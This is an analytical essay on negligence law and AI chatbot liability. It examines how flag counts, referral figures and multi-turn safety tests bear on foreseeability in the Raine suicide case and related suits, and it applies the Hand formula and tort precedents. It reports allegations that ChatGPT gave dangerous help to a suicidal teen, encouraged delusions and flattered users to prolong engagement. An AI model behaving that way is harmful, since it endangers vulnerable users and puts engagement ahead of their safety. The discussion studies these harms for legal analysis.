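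Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI's lawyers argued that a full reading of the chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause Adam Raine's death. They wrote that he had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that they also said he had told ChatGPT in his last weeks that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted.

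Both sides' figures lack a denominator.

| Figure | Who cites it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 377 messages flagged for self-harm | The Raines | How many messages the system scored |
| 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT | The Raines | How many of them were warnings or referrals to help |
| More than 100 referrals to help | OpenAI | How many messages called for a referral |

A reply that gives the number of a suicide hotline also mentions suicide, so some of OpenAI's 100 referrals are probably among the 1,275 mentions that the Raines cite against it. The 100 referrals equal about 27% of the flagged messages or 47% of Adam's own mentions of suicide, but neither percentage is a referral rate, because the public figures don't show which messages received referrals.

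The complaint allows a rough estimate of the share of Adam's messages that were flagged. His use allegedly grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. If a chat means a message, and a few dozen means 36, then two or three flags a week was about 1% of his messages. Twenty flags in a week of 2,100 messages is also about 1%. The rise in flagged messages may therefore be due mostly to the rise in use.

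This helps OpenAI less than it might seem, because someone who writes about suicide 20 times a week is probably in more danger than someone who does so twice, however much else he writes. The weekly count is more relevant to how the user was doing than the share of flagged messages, which would matter to an engineer testing the moderation system.

OpenAI's complaint about selection is partly fair. Suppose a model gives a seriously harmful reply once in 1,000. A user who receives 300 replies a day for a month should expect nine of them. That is enough for a lawyer to quote, and someone who read only those nine would learn nothing about the other 8,991. But the good replies don't make the bad ones harmless, even if ChatGPT made 100 referrals before it gave dangerous help. The Raines' lawyers also include some of this context, acknowledging that ChatGPT answered explicit statements of intent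 with "gentle suggestions to reach out for help" before it carried on talking.

Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts may help OpenAI on causation, because they suggest that something other than ChatGPT contributed to his death. But they may hurt it on foreseeability. OpenAI's lawyers know about these thoughts because he told the chatbot, which is evidence that the system had received a warning. The 100 referrals may also both help and hurt OpenAI, because they suggest that the model repeatedly detected signs of crisis. PC Gamer quotes OpenAI attributing the harm partly to Adam's "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. That phrase comes from a long list of kinds of misuse, and the company will find it hard to reconcile with its own count of referrals.

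### Reading the log forward

A juror reads Adam's messages knowing how he died, but when he sent them, they were among the messages of hundreds of millions of people. In the memorandum supporting coordination, filed with San Francisco Superior Court, plaintiffs' lawyers wrote that ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users in August 2025 and concluded that "consumers are at risk at an industrial scale". OpenAI could use the same figure to show how many conversations its systems had to tell apart.

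OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users, or about a million of 700 million people, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of that million die by suicide within a month. Anyone who reads the log of a user who died will find explicit warnings, but the same warnings appear in the logs of 9,999 other users for each one who died. The signs were real, but on these numbers nobody could have predicted from them that a particular user would die.

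A negligence claim, however, requires a risk large enough to justify a precaution, not that kind of prediction, and precautions differ in how much they burden the other 9,999 people. Sending the police to a million homes every week would do great harm. Refusing to discuss suicide methods with any of the million would inconvenience some of them and endanger few, so a company could reasonably do it without knowing who was going to die. The defence that OpenAI couldn't have picked him out is therefore much stronger against the claim that it should have called the police than against the claim that ChatGPT should have refused to answer.

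The counts of flagged messages suggest that OpenAI could have picked Adam out of a much smaller group. Suppose the moderation system wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless messages. A user who sends 2,100 messages a week would get about two false flags. If the errors were independent, the chance of 20 or more in a week would be less than one in a trillion. But they aren't independent, because a novelist writing a chapter about suicide could set off the system dozens of times. So a high count can rule out random error, but it can't distinguish a novelist from someone in danger.

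The lawyers quote Adam's own statements of intent and his reports of earlier attempts, and they allege that ChatGPT's memory had stored his age, 16. All of this existed before he died. A developer could also have defined the reference class in advance as "minors who repeatedly say they intend to kill themselves". If the allegations are accurate, the flags are strong evidence that Adam's risk was detectable at the time, even though his death was not predictable.

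The scores' value as evidence of what OpenAI knew depends on when they were calculated. Edelson PC alleges that the system ran in real time behind every conversation. If so, the scores existed while Adam was alive, and a court would have to decide whether a company should have known what was in a log that no employee had read. If the lawyers ran the saved messages through OpenAI's moderation tool after his death, the scores would show only what the company could have detected. The complaint is less definite about whole conversations than about single messages. It says that OpenAI's technology could examine patterns across a conversation and that doing so "would have revealed" warning signs, which leaves open whether OpenAI ever did this for Adam.

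The moderation system was also fallible. The lawyers cite an accuracy of up to 99.8% on self-harm content from OpenAI's documentation. At 2.5 billion messages a day, an error rate of two in 1,000 would still mean five million wrong classifications daily, so a single flag is weak evidence. The lawyers also allege that a photograph Adam uploaded on his last night, which they consider an obvious sign of danger, scored 0%. OpenAI could argue that the system therefore gave no warning when it mattered most. The lawyers answer that the system already had months of context, and that scoring the picture without it was part of the defect.

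### What the safety tests had measured

The two sides may also disagree about which conversations to count when they describe the model's safety. GPT-4o, the model Adam used, allegedly scored 100% in OpenAI's tests on requests for self-harm instructions. According to the Raines' lawyers, an OpenAI document from August 2025 suggests that each of those tests consisted of a single question. When OpenAI tested GPT-4o on conversations with several turns, the model's score fell to 73.5%.

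If users normally had long conversations with the product, the lower figure is closer to what a user like Adam faced. The test requests were chosen to be difficult, so the figure doesn't measure how often the product fails in real use. The two tests may also have used different requests, so the number of turns may not explain the whole drop.

The date matters more for breach. OpenAI published the 73.5% four months after Adam's death, and the lawyers don't allege that the company had the figure before then. But testing a chatbot over several turns requires no new science, unlike discovering that phenol can pass through invisible cracks. On the day the Raines first sued, OpenAI wrote that it had "learned over time" that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". The lawyers treat this as an admission that the company knew. It would support finding a breach only if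 OpenAI had learned this, or should have, before April 2025, and the passage gives no date.

### A gunman's plans

OpenAI makes a more direct argument about foreseeability in a woman's lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. She alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the suit. The company argued in September 2026 that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him. The case had not reached trial by December.

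The strength of this argument depends on what he wrote. Suppose that in a given week one user in 1,000 asks how a gun works, and one in 1,000 asks when some public building is busiest. If the two questions were unrelated, about 700 of 700 million users would ask both that week by coincidence. After a shooting, the pair of questions looks like a plan, but beforehand it would have matched hundreds of people with no such intention. The company's argument would be far weaker if a user stated that he wanted to kill people, and its position would then be much the same as it is over Adam's statements.

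A company can also foresee one kind of harm and not another. In April 2026, Judge Seeborg refused to pause a separate federal wrongful-death suit against OpenAI while the California state cases went ahead. One of his reasons, according to the Daily Journal, was that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks a defendant knew about, which may differ between self-harm and harm to others. Hundreds of flagged messages about suicide would therefore do little to prove that OpenAI should have expected a shooting.

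### Individual stories and claims about design

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the suits were coordinated and contain large identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. They cite incidents in which ChatGPT allegedly encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, or assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They combine these incidents with allegations about how the company works, including rushed safety testing, easily bypassed guardrails, warnings from insiders, and models that flatter users to keep them talking.

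The two kinds of evidence make up for each other's weaknesses. An incident shows that the harm is real, but not how common it is or whether anyone could have prevented it. An allegation about rushed testing bears directly on breach because it concerns what the company did beforehand, but a jury may find it abstract without a victim. However, the incident can also make the design choice look worse than it did when the company made it. Keeping a conversation friendly and continuous is an ordinary aim for a consumer product, but jurors who have just read about a death may struggle to see it as one.

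A single incident also proves more in a case about misleading claims than in one about negligence. If a company had promised that its chatbot never gives dangerous advice, one dangerous reply would prove the promise false, whatever the failure rate. Companies usually promise something vaguer, and then the failure rate matters. Florida had brought a similar suit in June, so nine state courts may consider many of the same claims. All nine suits were still recent in December, and reviewing the same incidents in nine courts would not provide evidence of any more incidents.

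The private suits have the same structure. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three in October, including one over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. His family's lawyers allege that ChatGPT, unprompted, led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. The lawyers expected the case to join the coordinated proceedings in San Francisco.

Mathias's father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Those words seem ominous only to someone who knows what happened to Mathias. Eudaimonia is the ancient Greek idea of a life well lived, and a system that flagged those words would also flag philosophy students' conversations.

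In this respect, his case is almost the reverse of Adam Raine's. The lawyers say that Mathias had no history of mental health problems, which makes it harder for OpenAI to blame something else for his death. But a company has far fewer warning signs to notice when a user has no such history and is discussing philosophy. The family's better argument may be about design, for example that a chatbot should not hold long, bleak conversations with any 15-year-old. That argument doesn't depend on spotting a warning in this log.

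### Twenty million conversations

Copyright suits against AI companies have produced far more argument about denominators, partly because the parties disagree about how often the models reproduce protected text. Courts don't always need to settle that question to rule. In October 2025, Judge Sidney Stein refused to dismiss authors' claims that ChatGPT's answers infringe their books. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Can’t Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025) reports that he relied on two answers about novels by George R.R. Martin. Two answers were enough at that stage because the authors only had to make a plausible case that infringing answers exist.

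The New York Times and other publishers in the same litigation also wanted to measure how often it happens. They asked for 120 million ChatGPT conversations, and OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million spanning about two years. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations, arguing that 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed. OpenAI (2025) objected that this would be "one of the largest transfers of private personal information ever ordered" by a federal trial court, and disproportionate to the needs of the case. Judge Stein upheld the order in January 2026, and the litigation was still pending in November.

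If OpenAI's percentage was right, about 2,000 of the 20 million conversations were relevant. If the company had handed over only those, the publishers could still have calculated rates by dividing by 20 million, but they would have had to trust that the search had missed nothing. Even if an expert had read 3,000 of the remaining conversations at random and found none that were relevant, the rule of three would still allow a rate as high as one in 1,000, or about 20,000 missed conversations, ten times as many as the search had found.

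Measuring a rarer output requires a larger sample. The table assumes an output that occurs in one conversation in a million.

| Conversations sampled | Expected cases | Chance of finding none | 95% upper bound if none appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 37% | 1 in 330,000 |
| 5 million | 5 | 0.7% | 1 in 1.7 million |
| 20 million | 20 | 2 in a billion | 1 in 6.7 million |
| 120 million | 120 | practically zero | 1 in 40 million |

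With 20 expected cases, chance alone could easily make the estimated rate 44% too high or too low, and with 120 the margin is still about 18%. Splitting the sample quickly reduces its statistical power. A claimant who wants to know whether failures became more common after a particular update might compare months, but 20 million conversations over two years come to about 830,000 a month, and each month would have less than one expected case.

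A sample of this kind would reveal little about what happened to Adam Raine. Suppose a company holds 20 billion conversations and samples 20 million, or one in 1,000. A user who had 1,000 conversations over several months would contribute about one of them. An analyst might see a single worrying exchange but not how the user changed from week to week. With names removed, the analyst couldn't link a user's conversations even if the sample included several. To measure how often long use ends in a crisis, an expert would have to sample users and read each one's whole history, which would intrude much more on their privacy. The users with the most relevant histories would also have the most reason to object. As a compromise, an independent expert could work inside the company's systems and report only totals.

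### How large a sample is enough

In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers allege that Claude infringes their rights in song lyrics. They wanted a sample of users' prompts and Claude's answers, and Anthropic argued for a smaller one. An Anthropic data scientist supported the company's position with a declaration about statistics. Claude had formatted a citation in the declaration and given a real article the wrong title and authors. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen struck the paragraph containing the citation and ordered Anthropic to produce five million prompts with their answers.

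A dispute like this is usually about how precise the estimate must be. If an output has a true rate of *p*, and the parties want an estimate within a fraction *r* of it 95% of the time, they need a sample of about

*n* = 3.84 / (*p* × *r*²)

Suppose users ask for lyrics once in 100,000 prompts. Estimating that rate to within 50% takes a sample of about 1.5 million prompts, to within 25% about 6 million, and to within 10% about 38 million. If the rate were ten times lower, each sample would have to be ten times larger.

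Rare outputs need large samples, so a company weakens its case for a small sample by arguing that the disputed output is very rare. A small random sample will probably contain no examples of a rare failure, and a lawyer can present that to a jury as a clean record. The other side could search for the failure deliberately, but the examples it found would not be a random sample, so they would not show how often the failure happens. The most useful evidence would include both a random sample to estimate the failure rate and a targeted search to show what the failure looks like. Bernstein and Baird's radiology experiment suggests that a disclosed error rate can change verdicts, so both sides in an injury case would have good reason to dispute how an expert calculated it.

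### A false answer that did not prove negligence

A Georgia court has ruled on whether one false output proves carelessness, though the case was about defamation. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely told him that the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. The journalist soon realised this was wrong and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI, and to win he had to prove at least negligence. In May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

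OpenAI gave evidence that it had worked to reduce false answers and had warned users to expect some. Cason found that Walters had not shown what a reasonable company would have done differently. Walters had argued that a careful company would not release a system it knew could invent damaging statements about people. Cason rejected this argument because it would make OpenAI liable for any error, however much care it took, which is strict liability and not negligence. Her other reasons for ruling against him included that a reasonable reader who had seen ChatGPT's warnings would not have taken the answer as fact, and that Walters had suffered no damage.

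The judge's reasoning on negligence is consistent with the fact that, in a large deployment, even a careful developer's system will produce some false statements about real people. Walters did not identify a specific precaution that OpenAI should have taken and didn't. The Raines' lawyers at Edelson PC have tried to identify one. They allege that OpenAI could already stop a conversation when a user asked for copyrighted text, and chose not to use that ability when a user talked about suicide.

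The decision is poor evidence that courts can resist hindsight bias. A judge made it, nobody had been hurt, and the only person known to have read the false answer had checked it. Jurors in a case like the Raines' would have to apply the same rule after reading the last messages of a boy who died.

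## Which probability negligence law should use

A company whose chatbot answers billions of messages a day knows before launch that some answer will eventually hurt someone, so jurors who call that harm foreseeable may be right.

But a company can foresee harm and still take reasonable care. Whether its care was reasonable depends on which harm the court considers and what the company could sensibly have done to prevent it.

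### How broadly to describe the harm

Suppose a chatbot answers a million questions a day about medicines, and one answer in 100,000 recommends a dangerous dose. Halfway through a conversation about cooking, a man with kidney disease asks how many tablets he can take with dinner, and one of these dangerous answers injures him. A court could describe what happened in at least three ways.

| Description of the harm | What the company should have expected | Effect on the foreseeability test |
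|---|---|---|
| This answer, given to this man | Practically no chance of it | No defendant could foresee anything |
| A dangerous dose, given to a patient who asks about medicines | About ten cases a day | The result depends on the evidence |
| Some harm to some user | Near certainty | Every large service could foresee everything |

Courts can distinguish a careful company from a reckless one by asking how probable a dangerous dose was, because a company can test for dangerous doses, count complaints about them and compare itself with its rivals. The two companies would get the same result if courts asked instead about the probability of the exact answer or of any kind of harm. Any long answer is improbable word for word, so every developer would escape liability under the first approach. Under the second, foreseeability would no longer limit liability.

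Courts already work near this middle level. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, reviews American law and finds that juries deciding breach don't have to ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the exact injury. The legal scholar Jonathan Cardi gives the example of two friends who get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers in a parked car, but they are equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same range of dangers. To decide causation, courts ask whether the injury was of the same general nature as the risk the defendant should have foreseen.

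English courts take a similar approach to physical injury. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), which Abungu cites, workers in Edinburgh had left a manhole open under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell into the hole while an eight-year-old boy was playing there, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords held that it was enough that anyone could have expected a child who played with a paraffin lamp to get burned, even though nobody could have expected an explosion.

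Abungu expects claimants in AI cases to describe the risk in general terms, and developers to emphasise the particular chain of events. In one of the article's examples, a software agent that schedules operations moves a heart patient down the list by mistake, and the patient dies. The developer could argue that no reasonable developer would have predicted the interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data that led to the error. In states such as New York, judges look closely at the particular facts when they decide whether the defendant owed a duty of care, so this argument could end the case before a jury heard it.

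Abungu wants judges in those states to ask more broadly whether someone suffered a personal injury through the "misuse, misalignment, or malfunction" of an autonomous agent. (Misalignment here means behaviour that conflicts with what people intended.) If so, the developer owed a duty, and the jury would decide whether the developer had behaved reasonably.

Almost any injury by an agent would seem to qualify, so this is close to asking about harm of any kind. Abungu accepts that breadth because the proposal covers only duty in personal injury cases and leaves the detailed questions for later stages. But this makes the later stages more important, and jurors decide them knowing the outcome. Abungu says that courts must always avoid hindsight bias, but recommends no change to the rules on breach because, Abungu argues, they give both sides a fair chance. The jurors in Kamin and Rachlinski's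 drawbridge experiment also had a fair rule to apply, and they still showed hindsight bias.

### Whether anyone can foresee what AI will do

Some scholars doubt that a developer can foresee even the kind of harm. Curtis Karnow, a California judge, argued in *The Application of Traditional Tort Theory to Embodied Machine Intelligence* (2016) that negligence and strict liability are probably both inadequate for truly autonomous robots. Foreseeability is central to both, and a robot that works out for itself how to reach a goal may do so in ways its makers did not predict.

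Rachum-Twaig, in *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?* (2020), similarly describes the actions of such systems, including ones that exist only as software, as "almost inherently unforeseeable". One example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users. Microsoft shut it down in March 2016 after it posted racist and misogynistic messages that surprised the company as well as the public. Rachum-Twaig argues that courts will struggle to say which precautions were reasonable while the technology keeps changing and producing new kinds of harm.

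This conclusion follows partly from the definition of AI, since Rachum-Twaig concentrates on the characteristics that lead to actions its designers can't foresee or explain. Whether Tay's failure was foreseeable also depends on how specifically it is described. Microsoft could more easily have predicted that strangers on Twitter would teach a chatbot to be abusive than it could have predicted the individual tweets, which was impossible. But anyone who says so today already knows what happened. Whatever Microsoft should have known in 2016, later developers can't claim that a chatbot repeating abuse was unforeseeable. Each new kind of failure can be unforeseeable only for a while, as phenol in the ampoules was until the 1951 textbook.

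Rachum-Twaig's proposed remedy may be more useful against hindsight bias than the diagnosis. The law would specify some precautions in advance, such as monitoring the system, continuing to support and patch it, and building in an emergency brake. A company that omitted them would be liable, while a claimant suing a company that adopted them would have to prove negligence under the ordinary rules. Because the list would predate the accident, knowledge of the accident could not influence it. But jurors might still have to decide whether the monitoring was good enough, and a claimant could argue that reasonable care required more.

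### A cricket ball and an oil spill

English courts have long accepted that a defendant may foresee a risk and reasonably do nothing about it. The leading authority is the House of Lords' decision in *Bolton v Stone* (1951). A cricket ball struck Miss Stone outside her home, just under 100 yards from the batsman, after clearing a fence whose top was 17 feet above the pitch. A neighbour testified that balls had hit his house or landed in his yard five or six times in 30 years. Two people who had been members of the club for more than 30 years called this hit altogether exceptional.

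The club could have foreseen that a ball might leave the ground, because balls had done so before. Miss Stone lost at trial, won in the Court of Appeal, and lost again in the House of Lords. According to Casebriefs' *Bolton v. Stone*, a summary for law students, the test was whether the risk to someone on the road was so small that a reasonable person, thinking about safety, would have taken no steps to prevent it. Lord Oaksey observed that people can foresee many risks, and that "life would be almost impossible" if they tried to guard against all of them.

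The judges considered how often balls had left the ground over decades of play, not the chance that any one delivery would injure someone. If the club bowled 10,000 balls a year, the six that left the ground in 30 years would be one in 50,000. By the same reasoning, a chatbot company can't expect a court to look only at the probability of failure per query. But the club's risk was still small after 30 years of play, whereas a popular chatbot may produce several serious failures in a day.

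Lord Reid, one of the judges in Miss Stone's case, limited that decision in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Miller Steamship Co Pty* (1966), a Privy Council case known as *The Wagon Mound (No 2)*. Furnace oil leaked from a ship into Sydney Harbour, then caught fire and damaged two other ships. Lord Reid said that people may disregard "a mere possibility which would never influence the mind of a reasonable man", but that a reasonable person would neglect a real risk, even a small one, only for a valid reason, such as the considerable expense of removing it. The ship's engineer could have stopped the leak at no cost, so the Privy Council held the ship's operators liable.

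Five years earlier, the Privy Council had considered the same fire and treated it as unforeseeable. The claimant in that case owned the wharf, and its own workmen had been welding near the oil. It had little reason to argue that anyone should have expected a fire, since that would have implied its own carelessness. The owners of the damaged ships could make that argument without accusing themselves. A finding that nobody could have foreseen a harm may therefore depend on what the parties had an interest in proving. This matters when a company and its business customer both call an AI failure unforeseeable.

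*Liability for Accident in Public Park* (Goudie, 2020) summarises a more recent cricket case, *Lewis v Wandsworth*, in which a hard ball injured a woman on a path beside the pitch. The trial judge thought the council should have warned people that a match was in progress, and awarded her about £17,000. The High Court disagreed, holding that a foreseeable accident is not enough for liability and that a court must also consider how likely the accident was, how serious it might be and what anyone could have done to avoid it.

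### Knowing that someone will be hurt

If a company is nearly certain that its product will hurt people, a claimant might go further and accuse it of hurting them intentionally. American law gives this argument some initial support. The Restatement (Third) of Torts is an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics. *A Restatement (Third) of Intentional Torts?* (Simons, 2006) explains that under section 1, a person intends a result if they either act in order to produce it or act knowing that it is substantially certain to follow. This matters because intentional wrongdoers are liable for a broader range of consequences than negligent ones.

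The official commentary limits the argument by recommending that the substantial-certainty test apply only if the defendant knows that the conduct will harm a particular victim, or "someone within a small class of potential victims within a localized area". The users of a popular chatbot are neither a small class nor in one place. Simons considers the wording imperfect but the limit sensible. He thinks a manufacturer is not liable for battery, or any other tort, merely because it knows that its product is bound to injure some users badly.

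In *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012), Simons defended the distinction between knowing that an activity will injure some people and knowing that an act will injure a particular person. A construction firm may know from experience that workers will die over its next hundred projects. Few people would judge the firm the way they would judge a foreman who pours concrete over a man he can see. One problem with treating the two alike is that the firm's certainty depends on how many projects one counts together. If statistical knowledge counted as intent, a firm could become an intentional wrongdoer just by growing, even if it made every site as safe as possible.

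The same is true of chatbots. Suppose a model causes one injury per billion queries. A company that handles a billion queries a day should expect an injury every day. If a thousand companies each handled a million queries a day with the same model, each would go almost three years, on average, before causing one. The public would suffer the same number of injuries, but only the large company would be nearly certain to cause one in any given week.

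Unusual cases could still fall within the limit. Suppose a company discovers on a Friday that a faulty update is making its system recommend that the 40 diabetic patients of one clinic double their insulin, and leaves the system running until Monday. The potential victims are few, local and known, so a claimant could argue that the company was substantially certain of harming one of them.

Statistical knowledge is also part of the case for strict liability. According to the American Law Institute's commentary on defective products, which Simons quotes, manufacturers choose how much to spend on quality control, knowing that a predictable number of flawed products will reach customers. Their choice therefore involves some deliberation about how many people will get hurt. An AI company makes a similar choice when it decides how much testing to pay for.

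The comparison is imperfect in law. As the tort scholar Mark Geistfeld explains, the Restatement defines a manufacturing defect as a departure from the product's design, like a crack in one bottle out of thousands. A chatbot that by chance produces a harmful answer is working as designed. More importantly, the commentary gives a reason for strict liability, which makes manufacturers pay whether or not they were careless. A claimant who argues only that the company knew someone would get hurt is asking for strict liability but calling it negligence. Judge Cason rejected a similar argument in *Walters v. OpenAI* for that reason.

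### When scale changes the answer

Under the Hand formula, conduct can be nearly certain to cause harm without being negligent. Suppose each query has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a $10 million loss, roughly the value American regulators place on preventing one death. The expected harm is one cent per query, or $10,000 over a million queries and $10 million over a billion.

The company is considering two precautions that would each halve the risk. One is a filter that costs $2 million to build and nothing to run. The other is an extra check that costs 2 cents per query.

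| | 1 million queries | 1 billion queries |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm with no precaution | $10,000 | $10 million |
| Harm prevented by halving the risk | $5,000 | $5 million |
| Cost of the filter | $2 million | $2 million |
| Cost of the 2-cent check | $20,000 | $20 million |

At a million queries, neither precaution is worth its cost. At a billion, the company should build the filter, but the check would still cost four times as much as the harm it prevented.

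To see why, let *n* be the number of queries, *p* the chance of harm on each, *L* the loss, and *r* the fraction of the risk that a precaution removes. A precaution with a fixed cost *F* is worth buying if

*F* < *n* × *r* × *p* × *L*

so the case for it grows with every query. If a precaution costs *c* per query, *n* appears on both sides and cancels out, leaving

*c* < *r* × *p* × *L*

With these figures, the filter becomes worthwhile above 400 million queries, a number ChatGPT was handling in less than four hours by mid-2025. The check is worthwhile only if it costs less than half a cent per query, no matter how many people use the service.

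The useful figure is the expected harm that a particular precaution would have prevented, compared with what it would have cost. A claimant is most likely to quote the chance of at least one injury, but that doesn't determine whether omitting the filter or the check would be negligent. At 500 million queries, the chance is only 39%, so the company will probably harm nobody, but omitting the filter would be negligent because the filter would prevent $2.5 million of expected harm for $2 million. At 10 billion queries, the chance is 99.995%, but omitting the check would be reasonable because the check would cost $200 million to prevent $50 million of expected harm.

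Most real precautions have both kinds of cost. A filter also blocks some harmless answers, and it frustrates more people as use grows. If it wrongly blocked one harmless answer in 10,000, it would block about 100,000 over a billion queries. The filter in the example prevents $3 million more harm than it costs, so it would no longer be worth using if each wrongly blocked answer cost a user more than $30 on average. A user loses almost nothing when the filter blocks a recipe but may lose a great deal when it blocks an answer about a drug overdose.

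Some tort scholars reject this kind of calculation for physical injury. Gregory Keating, whom Abungu cites, argues that tort law should make people prevent physical harm as far as they reasonably can, even when the next precaution costs more than it saves. Keating might require the 2-cent check if the company could easily afford it. Lord Reid took a comparable view in *Bolton v Stone*, where he declined to consider how difficult it would have been to protect the road. He said that a club that could not play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk should not play there at all. But a court that followed either of them would still need to know how large the risk had looked beforehand.

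### The one precaution that would have worked

Hindsight can distort the Hand formula even when jurors accept the company's failure rate. Suppose the $10 million of expected harm is spread over 1,000 different failures that all looked equally likely before launch, so each accounts for $10,000. If preventing any one of them costs $200,000, no single repair is worth making, and making all of them would cost $200 million to prevent $10 million of harm.

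Then one of the failures kills a user. The claimant's expert identifies the repair that would have prevented it, and her lawyer compares its $200,000 cost with the $10 million loss, which makes the company look too mean to pay for an obvious bargain. Before the death, however, the repair would have prevented only $10,000 of expected harm for that $200,000, and the company had 999 equally good ways to spend the money.

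The 1,000 failures usually won't have looked equally likely, and a claimant can win by showing that this one accounted for a large enough share of the expected harm. If its share was 5%, a $200,000 repair would have prevented $500,000 in expected harm. The repair was worth its cost if that share was above 2%. A court should therefore ask what share of the risk a careful company would have assigned to this kind of failure before it happened. Earlier complaints, internal warnings and the forecasting methods available at the time could all help answer that. The claimant doesn't need to show that this failure had a large share if one precaution, like the $2 million filter, would have covered many of the failures.

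Gary Marchant and Rachel Lindor anticipated this argument in *The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System* (2012). They expected that after a crash, the injured person's lawyers could usually identify a change to the vehicle that would have prevented it. The cost of that one change would seem small compared with the injury. A manufacturer could therefore lose in court even if its vehicles crashed less often than human drivers. They worried that this would discourage companies from selling a safer technology.

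American evidence law offers some protection against hindsight bias. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant generally can't use a repair that the defendant made after the accident to prove negligence. She may be able to use it to show that the repair was feasible, if the defendant disputes that. The rule matters for AI companies because they often change a model or its instructions soon after a publicised failure. But it doesn't prevent an expert from independently proposing the same repair and testifying that a careful company would have thought of it.

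### Judging the whole fleet

In *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), Geistfeld proposed judging a self-driving system by the performance of the whole fleet. Every vehicle of the same model runs the same software, so one car's driving decisions reflect a shared design. If the manufacturer had tested the software adequately and the fleet was sufficiently safer than conventional vehicles, a court should not find the design defective because of one crash. The proposal concerns product liability, but the reasoning can also apply to breach in negligence.

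Judging a self-driving fleet as a whole leaves little room for hindsight. Suppose the fleet has had 100 crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 300. The claimant's crash raises the total to only 101, however vividly her lawyer describes it. A chatbot's conversations also share one model, so a court could ask whether the service as a whole was reasonably safe.

A standard of comparison would be harder to find for the chatbot. Governments and insurers have counted road crashes for decades, but nobody records how many people are harmed per medical question they ask a doctor, a search engine or a friend. A chatbot might be safer than a web search and more dangerous than a pharmacist, and the users who rely on it most may have no access to a pharmacist.

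Judging a fleet by its average crash rate can also excuse a careless omission. Suppose ten of the 100 crashes happened because the software misread one type of temporary road sign. Engineers had reported the fault, and correcting it would have cost $50,000. The fleet would still have a third as many crashes as human drivers, but leaving the fault uncorrected would be negligent, just as a surgeon with an excellent record is careless if she leaves a sponge inside a patient.

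This case differs from the 1,000 equally likely failures because the engineers had singled out the fault in their report before the claimant's crash. If the claimant's expert report were the first document to mention the road sign, the fleet's record would be a much better defence. A court can use the average to judge the decision to release the system, and can use evidence from before the accident to judge the decision not to make a particular repair.

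### Opacity as a defence

Opacity can also help a careless company. Geistfeld reports in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026) that opacity has led many tort scholars to conclude that claimants will usually be unable to prove negligence. According to Abungu, Yavar Bathaee has asked how a reasonable person could foresee a system's behaviour if the people who built it could not. Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland have argued that a claimant who can't retrace how the system reached its decision will probably fail to prove fault or causation.

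A company that relies on this argument may be confusing the mechanism of a failure with its frequency. Doctors can know that a drug damages the liver of one patient in 10,000 without knowing how, and nobody would call the next case unforeseeable. A developer that can't explain why its chatbot recommends dangerous doses can still count how often it does. If the count was high enough to justify a cheap precaution, the company can't excuse skipping it by saying the model is opaque.

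Abungu instead argues that developers chose to build opaque systems. Building on work by Selbst and two colleagues, Abungu describes opacity as a result of what engineers decide to leave out. Developers could use decision trees, sets of written rules or small neural networks, which are easier to understand, but they prefer large models because those perform better. Abungu concludes that developers should not escape liability by pointing to unpredictability they created.

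The argument is weaker for chatbots than for some other systems. No decision tree can hold an open-ended conversation, so the alternative to an opaque chatbot may be no chatbot, and a court would have to count the loss of everything useful it does. Abungu's point is more persuasive about smaller choices a company makes, such as whether to keep logs, let an agent alter a live database, or leave internet access open during a test. Each choice affects how much anyone can foresee or prevent, and each has a safer option that still leaves a working product.

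Abungu cites two California cases to support easing the claimant's burden. In both, the court made the defendants disprove causation because their own conduct had left the claimant without evidence. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired carelessly in the same direction, and the injured man could not tell whose shot had hit him. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard, so nobody could say how it had happened. These precedents could help a claimant against an AI company that failed to keep records it should have kept. But they concerned only causation, and the defendants had already breached a duty. Relaxing the test of foreseeability goes further, because it helps the claimant before she has shown that the developer did anything wrong.

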